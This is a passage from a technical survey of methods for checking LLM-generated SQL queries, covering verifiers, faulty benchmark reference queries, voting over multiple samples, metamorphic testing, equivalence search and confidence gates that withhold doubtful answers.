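| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 419 | 168 | 587 |
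| Wrong queries | 234 | 179 | 413 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

The system withholds about 35% of its answers, and nearly half of those were right. Of the 653 answers it gives, 234 (about 36%) are wrong, compared with 41% without any verifier. That is a small improvement for a minute of checking.

The strictest combination, which requires all three verifiers to accept, does better. Over all three benchmarks, it lowered the error rate among the answers given from 27% to 17%, but the system withheld 41 of every 100 answers, and about 24 of those 41 were correct.

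Whether a strict verifier is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Alrashed and colleagues use a score that adds 1 for a right answer, subtracts a penalty X for a wrong one and counts a withheld answer as 0. The system without a verifier scores 0.73 − 0.27·X per question, and the strict version scores about 0.49 − 0.10·X. The strict version scores higher when X is above about 1.4. At a penalty of 10, which they suggest for high-stakes uses, both scores are negative, so a system that never answered would do better than either.

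### When the labels are wrong

All of these rates depend on the benchmarks' reference queries, many of which are faulty. Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 of them. It accepted the generated query for the same question in 358 of those cases and rejected both queries in the other 709. Alrashed and colleagues examined 45 cases from each group by hand. The reference query was wrong or the question ambiguous in 43 cases from the first group and 20 from the second.

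One reference query for acres burned in North Carolina looked up 'NY'. Another counted the cities in a Virginia county without `DISTINCT`. It returned the correct count for the county in the question, but for another county it would return 36 instead of 16.

From these samples they estimate that about 674 of the rejected reference queries are faulty, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910. For BIRD the estimate is 349, or about 23% of the questions, close to the 26.5% of reference queries that experts changed in the corrected version used by Zhu and Choi. The samples contain only reference queries that the verifier had already rejected, so they don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that over two-thirds of the generator's failures are due to faulty labels.

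After accounting for these errors, the researchers estimate that synthetic execution rejects only about 4.2% of correct queries, down from 16.9%, and accepts about 41% of wrong ones, down from 59.5%. If those rates held on BIRD and 41.3% of the queries were still wrong, the system would withhold 27% of its answers, and 23% of the answers it gave would be wrong. The error rate would probably be lower, because some of the 41.3% are correct queries judged against a faulty reference.

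This estimate may overstate how well the verifier performs. Its developers also judged the samples, and they counted an ambiguous question as grounds for rejection even when the reference query was a reasonable interpretation of it.

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic checks with expert judgment on 585 queries generated for Spider and BIRD questions. Two experts had independently reached the same verdict on each query. Execution accuracy matched the experts' verdict in only 56% of cases. OpenAI's o3 model, which was given the query, its result and the database but no reference query, matched it in 85%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 82%.

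Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because the experts had accepted about 73% of the queries, and a judge that accepted everything would agree with them equally often. The published scores imply that o3 accepted about 37% of the wrong queries and rejected 6% of the correct ones, while Gemini accepted about 55% and rejected 4%. These error rates are in the same range as the corrected estimate for synthetic execution, but the cases were probably easier than average because Pei and colleagues dropped every query on which the experts disagreed.

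Faulty labels matter more as models improve. On 500 BIRD questions, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by Pei and colleagues' full method, in which another model uses the reference query to challenge the judge's verdict. For a model this strong, most of the queries labelled wrong may be right, and a verifier that accepts them scores lower than it should.

### Which signals predict a correct query

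A verifier that gives a score is more flexible than one that gives only a yes or no, because the operator can choose the score a query needs to pass. The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared many signals of correctness on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the most frequent one, which was correct for 45.1% of the questions.

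| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| The question's wording resembles the tables and columns used | 0.55 |
| The eight queries return the same result | 0.61 |
| The probability that the model gave its own query | 0.67 |
| The eight queries have the same text | 0.675 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 0.77 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together | 0.82 |

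Whether a query runs successfully gives no information about whether it is correct, as expected when most errors produce no error message. Agreement among several queries gives some, though a model can repeat the same mistake eight times. The judges, which were given the question, hint, schema and query but not the query's result, did better because they could compare the calculation with the question. Their advantage over agreement was greater on the simpler queries, where those from GPT-4o-mini often all agreed but were wrong.

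Judges from two companies worked better together than either alone because they made different mistakes. The correlation between their scores was only 0.43.

GPT-4o was good at judging queries for questions that involve ratios or percentages (0.81), which GPT-4o-mini got right only 28% of the time. It was worst on questions that needed grouping (0.61), where agreement among queries did slightly better, though there were only 69 such questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.69 as a judge when given only the question and the query. Adding the schema made no difference, but adding the hint raised the score to 0.72.

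These judges look much better than the direct critique by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A yes-or-no verdict also has an AUROC, which is the average of the share of correct queries accepted and the share of wrong queries rejected. The AUROC is (0.938 + 0.225) / 2, or 0.58, for direct critique and 0.66 for all three verifiers together.

One reason for the gap is that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a confident yes from a hesitant one. Another is that the Gemini verifiers judged queries from a stronger system, whose mistakes are harder to spot. In Richardson's test, GPT-4o-mini's score as a judge fell from 0.72 to 0.68 when the queries came from the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini. Current models make even subtler mistakes, so the 0.82 is probably too optimistic for current systems unless the models that judge queries have improved as much as the models that write them.

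Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise each of its own queries, which raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, or about 14 questions. When asked how confident it was in each final query, the model gave at least 90% for 99% of them, and more than half of those were wrong.

### Verifiers trained on examples

A judge requires an extra call to a large model for every question, so a smaller model trained for the job would be attractive. Richardson trained several such models on 6,400 queries with known outcomes. One was a simple classifier that used signals like those in the table, and the largest was a language model with 7 billion parameters.

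On databases included in training, the trained models reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80, as good as the GPT-4o judge. Richardson then held out each database in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The models' AUROCs fell to 0.66–0.67, while GPT-4o scored 0.71 averaged the same way. A larger model, more databases and explanations written by a stronger judge did not close the gap. The trained models seem to have learned the mistakes typical of particular databases, such as misusing a certain column.

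That would be good enough for a company with one stable database and a set of questions with checked answers, but risky for a product that connects to each new customer's data.

*TraceSQL* (2026) describes a lightweight trained verifier that bases its decision on named properties of the query, so a person can see why it rejected one. It also describes GradeSQL, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a query is correct. GradeSQL's training labels come from comparing queries' results with those of reference queries, so they presumably reflect the benchmarks' mistakes.

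### Changing the question and comparing results

Metamorphic testing lets programmers test software without knowing the right output. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. *MT-Teql* (2020), an early application to text-to-SQL, gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know sin(x) can still check that the program returns the same value for x and for π − x.

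Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, apply the idea to generated queries. In their example, a user asks for the customers who placed orders in 2024. The model writes `order_date = '2024'`, but the column holds full dates, so the result is empty. The system then asks the same model variations of the question:

| New question | Expected relation to the original result | Outcome |
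|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | every name is also in the original result | fails: two names, original empty |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | contains the original result | holds: anything contains an empty result |
| Orders in 2024, worked out step by step | same as the original result | fails: four names, original empty |

The system chooses the variations from a library of 26 rules, based on the mistakes the model has made on similar questions. It rejects a query if more than 80% of the expected relations fail.

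Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's queries and compared it with GPT-5.1 as a judge. They left out queries that failed to run.

| Benchmark | Method | Wrong queries caught | Rejected queries that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | changed questions | 56% | 78% |
| Spider | GPT-5.1 judge | 37% | 72% |
| BIRD | changed questions | 69% | 70% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.1 judge | 45% | 60% |

The method took 54 seconds per question on Spider and 73 on BIRD. Its lead over the judge may be partly due to the judge's weak setup. On Spider queries from three smaller models, GPT-5.1 caught every wrong query, but only 17% to 26% of the queries it rejected were wrong, roughly the same share as if it had rejected everything.

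Lin and colleagues found two main causes of failure in 100 cases that the method got wrong. The system sometimes chose rules that didn't touch the faulty part of the query, and the model sometimes made a new mistake while answering the changed question.

A more basic problem is that metamorphic testing can miss a mistake the model makes every time, because it finds misunderstandings that come and go with the wording. If the model always leaves out the status condition, the shop query returns 300 for January to June 2025 and 50 for July to December. These add up to the 350 it returns for the whole year, so every relation holds even though the condition is missing.

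*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, a method that checks the choice of tables and columns separately from the finished query. Changing "older than" to "younger than" in a question, for example, should leave the choice of columns unchanged. SQLHD has 17 such rules and uses about 12 model calls per question.

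On queries from GPT-3.5, GLM-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, the method had a recall of 82% to 98% and a precision of 55% to 72%. The paper in one place describes precision as a measure of false alarms and in another defines it over the queries judged free of errors, so these scores are hard to compare with those of other methods. People also inspected the discrepancies the program found, and it is unclear how much their inspection contributed to the results.

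### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Synthetic execution depends on a model generating data that exposes errors. Formal equivalence checking searches for such data systematically, but it needs two queries to compare. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) translates both queries into logical formulas and adds the condition that their results differ. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, then either finds a database on which the results differ or shows that none exists up to a given size.

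A single German customer with one cancelled order is enough to distinguish the correct shop query from the one that returns 350. To distinguish the correct query from the one that returns 400, the solver needs an order with two parcels, as in the synthetic test.

Proving that two queries agree on every possible database is impossible in general, so SpotIt stops at five rows per table. That limit seems to miss few differences, because the search found many more with two rows than with one, and hardly any more beyond three. This also supports the idea behind synthetic execution, since a tiny database can expose most errors if it contains the right rows.

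Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the search to ten systems' queries that had passed BIRD's usual test. When the search found a difference, it took under four seconds on average. The top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and it dropped from first place to fourth.

Most of the differences weren't caused by system errors. In a sample of 50 from the top system, the generated query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Most of the rest came from faulty reference queries. When every system disagrees with the reference query, the reference is more likely to be wrong than the systems. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the usual test but disagreed with the reference query on some other database. The reference query was faulty for 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong for only two.

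SpotIt covers only part of SQL. It could handle at least 93% of the query pairs from BIRD but only 51% to 61% of those from Spider 2.0, where many queries use window functions, which calculate values such as running totals across rows.

A live question has no reference query, so the search can't verify an answer by itself. A system could still use it to detect that two generated queries differ even though they return the same figure today. But if both lack the status condition, they are equivalent, and the search would correctly find no difference.

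## Generating several queries and comparing them

A language model can write different queries for the same question, so a system can generate several and compare their results. Their agreement is the share that return the same result. The system can choose the most common result without a reference query or a verifier, as most of the top entries on BIRD's leaderboard for single models do.

### Voting by result

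Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, describe a typical procedure. Their system uses Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, which they trained further to write SQL. For each question the system does the following:

1. Generate 16 queries, with a setting that makes the model's output vary more than usual.
2. Run each query on the database.
3. Discard the queries that fail or return no rows.
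4. Group the remaining queries by their results.
5. Return a query from the largest group. If groups tie, prefer the one that appeared first.

The vote picks the most common of the results r₁, r₂, … that remain after step 3, which is the r that maximises Σ [rᵢ = r]. If five queries for the shop question return 300, 300, 300, 350 and an error message, the vote returns 300, and the two mistakes do not affect the answer.

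The outcome of the vote depends on which results count as equal. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, treat a result as a set of rows, so row order and repeated rows do not matter. A list of completed German orders that contains order 101 twice because of the needless join to `shipments` still counts as equal to the correct list. Column order does matter, so "Anna, 100" and "100, Anna" go into different groups. A share written as 37.5 and the same share written as 0.375 also go into different groups. Correct queries can therefore split the vote. To limit this, Luo and colleagues first apply fixed rules that drop some unrequested columns and put common sets of columns in their usual order.

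### Partial agreement and second opinions

Luo and colleagues also count agreement cell by cell. For each cell of a query's result, they count how many queries returned the same value in the same place, with null cells counting as 0. The query's score is the average over its cells. Suppose four queries try to list the 2025 revenue of each German customer:

| Query | Result | Votes | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|
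| Correct | Anna 100, Bernd 200 | 1 | 3.50 |
| No status condition | Anna 150, Bernd 200 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Extra join to `shipments` | Anna 200, Bernd 200 | 1 | 3.25 |
| No country condition | Anna 100, Bernd 200, Claire 500 | 1 | 2.67 |

Ordinary voting ends in a four-way tie. With cell scores, the correct query wins with a score of (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.5, because all four queries return both names and Bernd's 200, and two return Anna's 100. When the result is a single number, as in the original shop question, cell scoring is the same as ordinary voting.

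The measured benefit is tiny. Luo and colleagues compared ways of choosing from the same queries on BIRD's development set:

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common result | 74.97% |
| Cell scores | 75.03% |
| A trained model that compares queries in pairs | 74.32% |
| Cell scores plus the trained model | 75.68% |
| The same, with a further rule for ties | 75.88% |

Using cell scores answered one more question correctly than ordinary voting. Adding the trained model gained about ten more, presumably because it uses the text of the queries as well as their results, although the model alone did worse than voting. Breaking ties in favor of the query whose structure appears in queries from the most sources, where a source is a combination of model and prompt, gained about three questions.

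A system can also reserve such comparisons for questions where the vote is close. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts the most common result if more than 60% of the queries return it. Otherwise, a language model compares one query from each of the two largest groups of queries with matching results, knowing which group is larger. It judges the pair three times, and the majority verdict decides. Compared with plain voting, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points on BIRD, depending on the model, and by 0.1 to 0.6 points on Spider.

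Each query's final score is its share of the votes multiplied by its win rate in the comparisons. When only two queries are compared, the loser's win rate is 0, so the query the model prefers always wins. A minority result can therefore win, but only if it comes second in the vote.

### When wrong queries agree

Kakkar and colleagues argue that voting favours correct answers because correct queries return the same result while wrong ones return different results. This is plausible because a question usually has one right answer and a query can go wrong in many ways. But the model can repeat a mistake. Suppose five queries for the shop question return 300, 350, 400, 400 and 400, so the vote returns 400. Three of the queries may have joined `shipments` because the model took revenue to mean money from shipped goods, and it will probably do so again if the system generates five more.

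How much this matters is easiest to see in an example from Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*. A model has given 20 responses to one question, 8 of them correct. If someone draws nine at random and takes the most common answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong responses all agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. When the wrong ones agree, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes. When they all differ, two votes are enough. The same 20 responses give these figures for other numbers of votes:

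| Votes drawn | Wrong responses all agree | Wrong responses all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 49.8% |
| 9 | 20.5% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

So generating more queries can make the answer worse, and a model's accuracy on single queries isn't enough to tell whether voting will help.

Kakkar and colleagues' SQL results don't fit their argument very well. Voting over 16 queries raised their model's accuracy on BIRD from 73.66% to 74.12%, a gain of about seven questions. At least one of the 16 queries was correct on 77.2% of the questions. Voting therefore missed an available correct query on about 3% of all questions, and on nearly 23% none of the queries was correct. The 16 queries contained only 3.37 different texts on average. Kakkar and colleagues explain that when the model can't solve a question, most of its queries make the same mistake.

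A much smaller version of Gemma 4 wrote an average of 6.31 different queries per question, and voting raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, from 68.45% to 70.73%. It gained more from voting than the stronger model did, but the stronger model was still more accurate without voting.

Reasoning before answering may also make mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. He measured the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem are identical. In the shop example, the four wrong answers are 350, 400, 400 and 400. Three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

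With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. None of the benchmarks involves databases. Three contain mathematics problems and two multiple-choice questions, one on graduate-level science and one on many subjects.

Reasoning didn't make voting worse overall in these tests, because it also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. Across eight models, none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

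Some SQL queries that benchmarks count as wrong agree with each other because they are correct. If the reference query is faulty and the model writes the correct query 16 times, the benchmark records 16 matching errors. Li and colleagues attribute about 30% of their system's failures on BIRD to faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions. Zhu and Choi sorted 64 failures, all of them results that had won a vote, and attribute most to the same causes. Wrong SQL queries therefore agree less often than the benchmarks suggest, but the genuine mistakes among those 64 show that a query with a missing condition, like the one behind the shop's 350, can also win a vote.

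### One model or several

Different models might make different mistakes, and early results suggested that combining their queries helps a great deal. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) reports that PET-SQL, a system from 2024, gained only 0.8 points on Spider from voting among queries by one model, but up to 6.9 points from voting among queries by several models. Models were weaker then, so there was more to gain.

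Luo and colleagues measured a smaller benefit on BIRD in 2026. They generated 32 queries per question, either all from one model or 16 from each of two. SIRIUS-32B is their own model, which they trained for SQL, and the two Qwen3 models are for general use or for programming:

| Source of the 32 queries | At least one correct | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| SIRIUS-32B | 78.4% | 73.1% |
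| Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Coder | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| SIRIUS-32B and Qwen3-Coder | 82.7% | 74.1% |

The best pair of models beat its better member by one point, about 15 questions. The two Qwen3 models together did worse than SIRIUS-32B alone, so using two models isn't always better than using one.

A model contributes more to a vote if it is consistently right than if it is occasionally right on hard questions. Luo and colleagues compared SIRIUS-32B with XiYanSQL-32B, another model trained for SQL. XiYanSQL-32B wrote at least one correct query in 16 for 78.6% of the questions, compared with 76.4% for SIRIUS-32B, but all 16 were correct for only 45.2%, compared with 65.0% for SIRIUS-32B. When each was paired with Qwen3-Coder, the vote was right 72.7% of the time with XiYanSQL-32B and 74.1% with SIRIUS-32B.

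Varying the instructions produces different queries without the expense of a second model. DeepEye-SQL prompts the same model in three ways. One prompt has it outline the query and then fill in the details, another gives it similar solved examples, and the third has it split the question into parts. Voting over the queries from all three prompts was right on 71.7% of BIRD questions, compared with 70.9% for the best single prompt. At least one query was correct for 81.1% of questions, compared with 78.5% for the best single prompt. The 0.8-point gain from voting is about the same as Luo and colleagues got from a second model.

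Using several models helps only to a limited extent because they share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

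These figures probably overstate the problem for SQL, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a query can return any number. Choosing models for their differences also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), sets of models picked for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable sets on all ten benchmarks, by up to 4.3 per 100 questions. None of the benchmarks tested SQL.

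The vote on Colombian law also suffered because weak models counted as much as strong ones. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a weighted vote, in which every model starts with a weight of 1 and loses a fixed fraction of its weight each time it is wrong. If two models that are often wrong each have a weight of 0.45 and return 400, a reliable model that returns 300 outvotes them as long as its weight is above 0.9.

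The weights are only as reliable as the evidence used to set them. Yang and colleagues update them using reference queries or, when no reference exists, by checking whether a query runs, a test that a query with a silent error can pass. On 100 tasks from Spider 2.0, the weighted vote solved 31%, the same as GPT-4.1 alone in the same system.

Models from five companies may still all return 350 if none of them has the shop's definition of revenue.

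### Votes for an empty result

Many systems, including ReToolSQL and *LEAF-SQL* (2026), remove empty results before the vote. This makes sense when a query uses a value like 'Germany' but the column holds 'DE', since that query returns no rows however often the model writes it. *LLMSQL*, which revised the older WikiSQL benchmark, gives some support for treating empty results with suspicion. It found that 49.25% of the original queries returned nothing, many because of mismatched capital letters.

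But the rule makes it impossible to return a correct empty answer if any wrong query returns rows. Suppose someone asks the shop for a list of completed orders from German customers in the second half of 2025. There are none, because the only German order from those months, order 103, was cancelled. Five queries might give the following:

| Queries | Result | Votes with empty results | Votes without empty results |
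|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | no rows | 4 | removed |
| One without the status condition | order 103 | 1 | 1 |

The system discards four correct queries and returns the cancelled order. Agreement among the remaining queries is then 100%, because only one is left.

*Memo-SQL* describes this problem in Alpha-SQL, an earlier system whose published scores the paper could reproduce only by discarding empty results in the vote. The paper calls the assumption behind this rule questionable and recommends excluding only queries that fail to run.

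Luo and colleagues first try to repair a query that returns nothing, for example by replacing a value with a similar one from the database, and accept the first repair that returns rows. This produces rows for about half of the empty queries. Those that remain empty get a cell score of 0, so a correct empty result can't win there either. A query whose only result is a null also gets 0 because null cells don't count, whereas a rule that removes only empty tables would leave it in the vote.

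A safer system would treat "no rows" like any other result when comparing queries, then check it if it is selected. The test described earlier, which checks whether any single condition matches nothing in the database, would flag 'Germany' but not the correct query for order 103's months.

### How many queries to generate

Each additional query requires another model call and another run on the database, and the benefit shrinks quickly. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of queries generated by one model from 8 to 16, they obtained a correct query on only 27 or 28 more BIRD questions. With 16 queries, voting picked a wrong result on 100 to 122 questions for which at least one query was correct. Improving the selection method could therefore help more than doubling the number of queries.

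Running the calls at the same time keeps the wait short. DeepEye-SQL takes 17.8 seconds per question on eight graphics processors, processing about 23,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and generating another 23,000. On the same model, Alpha-SQL took 377 seconds and CHESS took 284, and both were less accurate.

A system that generates queries one after another can stop early without changing the outcome of the vote. With a limit of 16 queries, it can stop once nine return the same result, since the other seven can't outvote them. In the shop example, with a limit of five, it could stop once three queries returned 400, which may save queries but still gives the wrong answer.

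Other rules require less evidence to stop. *EvoSQL* (2026) stops improving its queries once a set share of the best ones return the same result with high confidence. *R³-SQL* (2026) instead uses a model to inspect the queries and determine whether to generate more. This could help when none of the existing queries is right, provided the model detects the problem.

Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, study a related problem, which is how many runs it takes to learn how consistently a system handles a question. After each run a judge marks the query right or wrong. They define consistency as

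consistency = max(number right, number wrong) / number of runs,

and count it as settled when it stays within five percentage points over the next 30 runs. They trained small prediction models to recognise this moment from the number of runs so far, the current consistency and how much it has recently varied.

The method was tested on 127 questions, 83 from BIRD and 44 from two companies, with 100 runs of GPT-4.1 for each. It needed 35% fewer runs than a standard statistical rule, which stops once the estimate is precise enough. Only 21% of the questions settled within the first ten runs, so measuring consistency this precisely takes many runs even with a good stopping rule. A system that only needs to pick a result can stop much sooner.

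The runs also show that a vote often has little to decide. On the average BIRD question, 95% of the runs got the same verdict, either right or wrong. For the two companies' questions, the figures were 84% and 94%.

Consistency by this definition doesn't measure correctness, since a question that the model gets wrong 100 times out of 100 has a consistency of 100%. The verdicts in the experiment came from reference queries, but a live system would need a verifier instead. To imitate an imperfect verifier, Anavi and colleagues reversed 5% or 15% of the verdicts at random, and the predictions got only slightly worse. A real verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it accepts the shop query that returns 400 the first time, it will probably accept it every time, and the record will quickly settle on the wrong verdict.

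## Withholding doubtful answers

Voting selects a result even when five queries for the shop question return 300, 350, 400, nothing and an error message. A system could instead treat such disagreement as a reason not to answer. To do this, it needs a gate, a rule that scores each answer and then shows it, flags it with a warning or withholds it.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions a system chooses to answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system would get 80 of 100 questions right, and its operator can choose how high an answer must score before the system shows it:

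| Setting | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Moderate | 80 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 50% | 4% |

The strict setting cuts the error rate to 4% but withholds 32 correct answers. This trade-off depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers scored alike, showing only half of the answers would leave the error rate at 20%.

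### A confidence score put to the test

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* audits a gate that a company uses in its product. The company's founders, Raghu Venkat and Tricha Anjali, carried out the audit. The gate's designers had chosen the confidence score's weights and thresholds by judgement, and nobody had measured whether a high score meant a correct answer.

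The score is a weighted average of up to five parts:

| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.30 | whether the tables exist, the joins link columns that share values, and the result is free of stand-in codes such as -1 for "unknown" |
| Numbers | 0.20 | whether figures in the written answer appear in the returned rows |
| Safety | 0.20 | the lower of two values: a checklist for unsupported claims, and the agreement among five separately generated answers |
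| Retrieval | 0.20 | nothing in this test, since every value came from a database |
| Completeness | 0.10 | the share of the question's parts that the answer covers |

The gate shows answers that score at least 0.80, flags those that score from 0.60 up to 0.80, and withholds the rest. Some failures cap the score at 0.59 regardless of the average: a missing table, a bad join, a stand-in code reported as a value, a number not found in any returned row, or an unsupported claim. If there is too little to measure, the score can't exceed 0.79.

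For each of the two joined columns, the join check calculates the share of distinct values that also occur in the other column, and it requires the larger share to be at least 85%. In the shop, a query that matched `order_id` with `customer_id` would fail, because the order numbers (101 to 104) and customer numbers (1 to 3) have no value in common. The needless join to `shipments` passes, since every order number in `shipments` also occurs in `orders`. As noted earlier, the number check also accepts 350.

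For the test, GPT-5.1 answered BIRD's 1,534 questions five times each, with the hints. The system scored the first answer and used the other four only to measure agreement. GPT-5.4 then labelled the answers, using the reference queries as a guide but allowing for differences in form and for faulty references. Of the 1,515 answers with a clear label, 72.9% were correct.

The score had an AUROC of 0.624, where guessing would give 0.5. The gate withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers and 35.7% of the correct ones, so it was only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

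### Agreement did nearly all the work

Venkat and Anjali then changed one part of the score at a time and recalculated it. Without agreement, the AUROC fell to 0.572. Agreement alone reached 0.721, well above the complete score. They define it as

A = (1/K) · Σ [result k matches the result of the shown answer],

where K is 5 and the sum includes the shown answer itself. If the shown answer has no successful query behind it, A is 0. Two results match if they have the same number of rows and one contains all the columns of the other, so an extra column doesn't count as disagreement.

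The five queries from the previous section return 300, 350, 400, 400 and 400. If the system takes the first answer, 300, as its candidate, A is 1/5 and a gate based on agreement withholds it, although it is correct. If one of the 400s had come first, A would be 3/5 and the gate would show 400 with a warning.

The designed score wasted this signal. Its safety part took the lower of agreement and the checklist, and the checklist dropped to zero whenever a judge model found an unsupported claim anywhere in the reply. Such claims were common because the product's instructions told the model to add comparisons and interpretation to its answers. One reply, for example, said that super strength "appears frequently in the dataset" on the basis of a single count. That is a fault, but it is little evidence of whether the figure the user asked for was wrong. The gate capped the scores of 30% of the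 answers for unsupported claims, and 71.9% of those answers were correct, about the same as overall.

### Planted failures

The checks themselves worked when the failure was one they were built for. Venkat and Anjali took answers labelled correct and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. Where the error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new rows, so that the text fitted the broken result. The gate had already withheld between a third and two fifths of these answers before the change, so the last column leaves those out:

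| Planted error | Withheld | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Table that doesn't exist | 100% | 39 of 39 |
| Join on unrelated columns | 100% | 38 of 38 |
| Stand-in code reported as a value | 100% | 36 of 36 |
| Number that is in no returned row | 100% | 36 of 36 |
| Date filter off by a year | 90% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong calculation, such as an average for a sum | 75% | 26 of 37 |
| Reversed sorting or comparison | 75% | 29 of 40 |
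| Half the rows or a column missing | 70% | 28 of 40 |

Fixed rules detect the errors in the top four rows, and a judge model has to detect the others. These rates are far above the 43.7% for wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced on its own. Planting an error that a check is designed to detect shows that the check works, but current models rarely invent tables, and failing to exclude a cancelled order isn't on the list.

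### A rule fixed before the test

Venkat and Anjali had found these weaknesses by studying the BIRD answers, so any new rule would look good on BIRD. They chose a new rule, its thresholds and four hypotheses before generating any answers to Spider questions. In the new rule the score is A. The gate still withholds an answer for a missing table, a bad join or a reported stand-in code. Lesser problems, such as an untraceable number or a judge's objection to the answer itself, can only lead to a warning. With five answers, the gate shows an answer without a warning if at least four agree and no check finds a problem, shows it with a warning if three agree, and withholds it otherwise.

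GPT-5.1 got 92.6% of the 983 clearly labelled Spider answers right. The results were:

| Rule | AUROC | Shown without warning | Correct among those | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed score | 0.566 | 49.7% | 93.9% | 49.0% | 54.8% |
| Agreement with checks | 0.725 | 73.6% | 95.7% | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Agreement alone | 0.749 | 90.4% | 95.5% | 3.7% | 35.6% |

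AUROC improved by 0.159 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.221), clearly more than chance would explain. Fewer correct answers are withheld partly because the gate withholds fewer answers overall, including wrong ones. Even so, to stop the same share of wrong answers, the designed score would have to withhold about 31% of the correct ones, compared with 8.8% for the new rule.

The benefit to users is smaller than one would expect from the AUROC. Without any gate, 7.4% of answers were wrong, compared with 4.3% of those the new rule showed without a warning. Agreement alone did almost as well at much higher coverage, because the extra checks moved 157 correct answers and only 9 wrong ones out of the group shown without a warning. Those nine were still shown, with a warning, so the checks withheld no additional wrong answers. On these tidy benchmark databases, the checks mostly reduced coverage. They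 might be more useful on messier records, but nobody has tested that.

An empty query result was an unreliable sign of a wrong answer. On BIRD, answers based on an empty result were right less than 7% of the time. The researchers therefore predicted the same for Spider, but 27 of the 37 such answers were right there, perhaps because the correct result for some Spider questions is empty.

A second model helped more than the checks did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and using its answers to break ties between answers with equal agreement raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800. Averaging agreement with GPT-5.1's estimate of how likely its own answers were to be right gave an AUROC of 0.837. That gain is less certain because GPT-5.1 and the labelling model come from the same company, and the gain shrank to 0.027 when the labels came from the benchmark's own strict comparison.

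The test also included only 73 wrong Spider answers, fewer than the minimum of 100 the researchers had set. Two people checked only ten of the labels, and they agreed with all ten. The researchers also lost the original test software and had to rebuild it between fixing the rule and running the test. The direction of the result still seems reliable, because agreement beat the designed score on both benchmarks and under every set of labels.

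### Full agreement on a wrong answer

At least four of the five samples agreed on 40 of the 73 wrong Spider answers. The paper opens with an example of how this happens, modelled on real cases. A safety officer asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The model's query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier.

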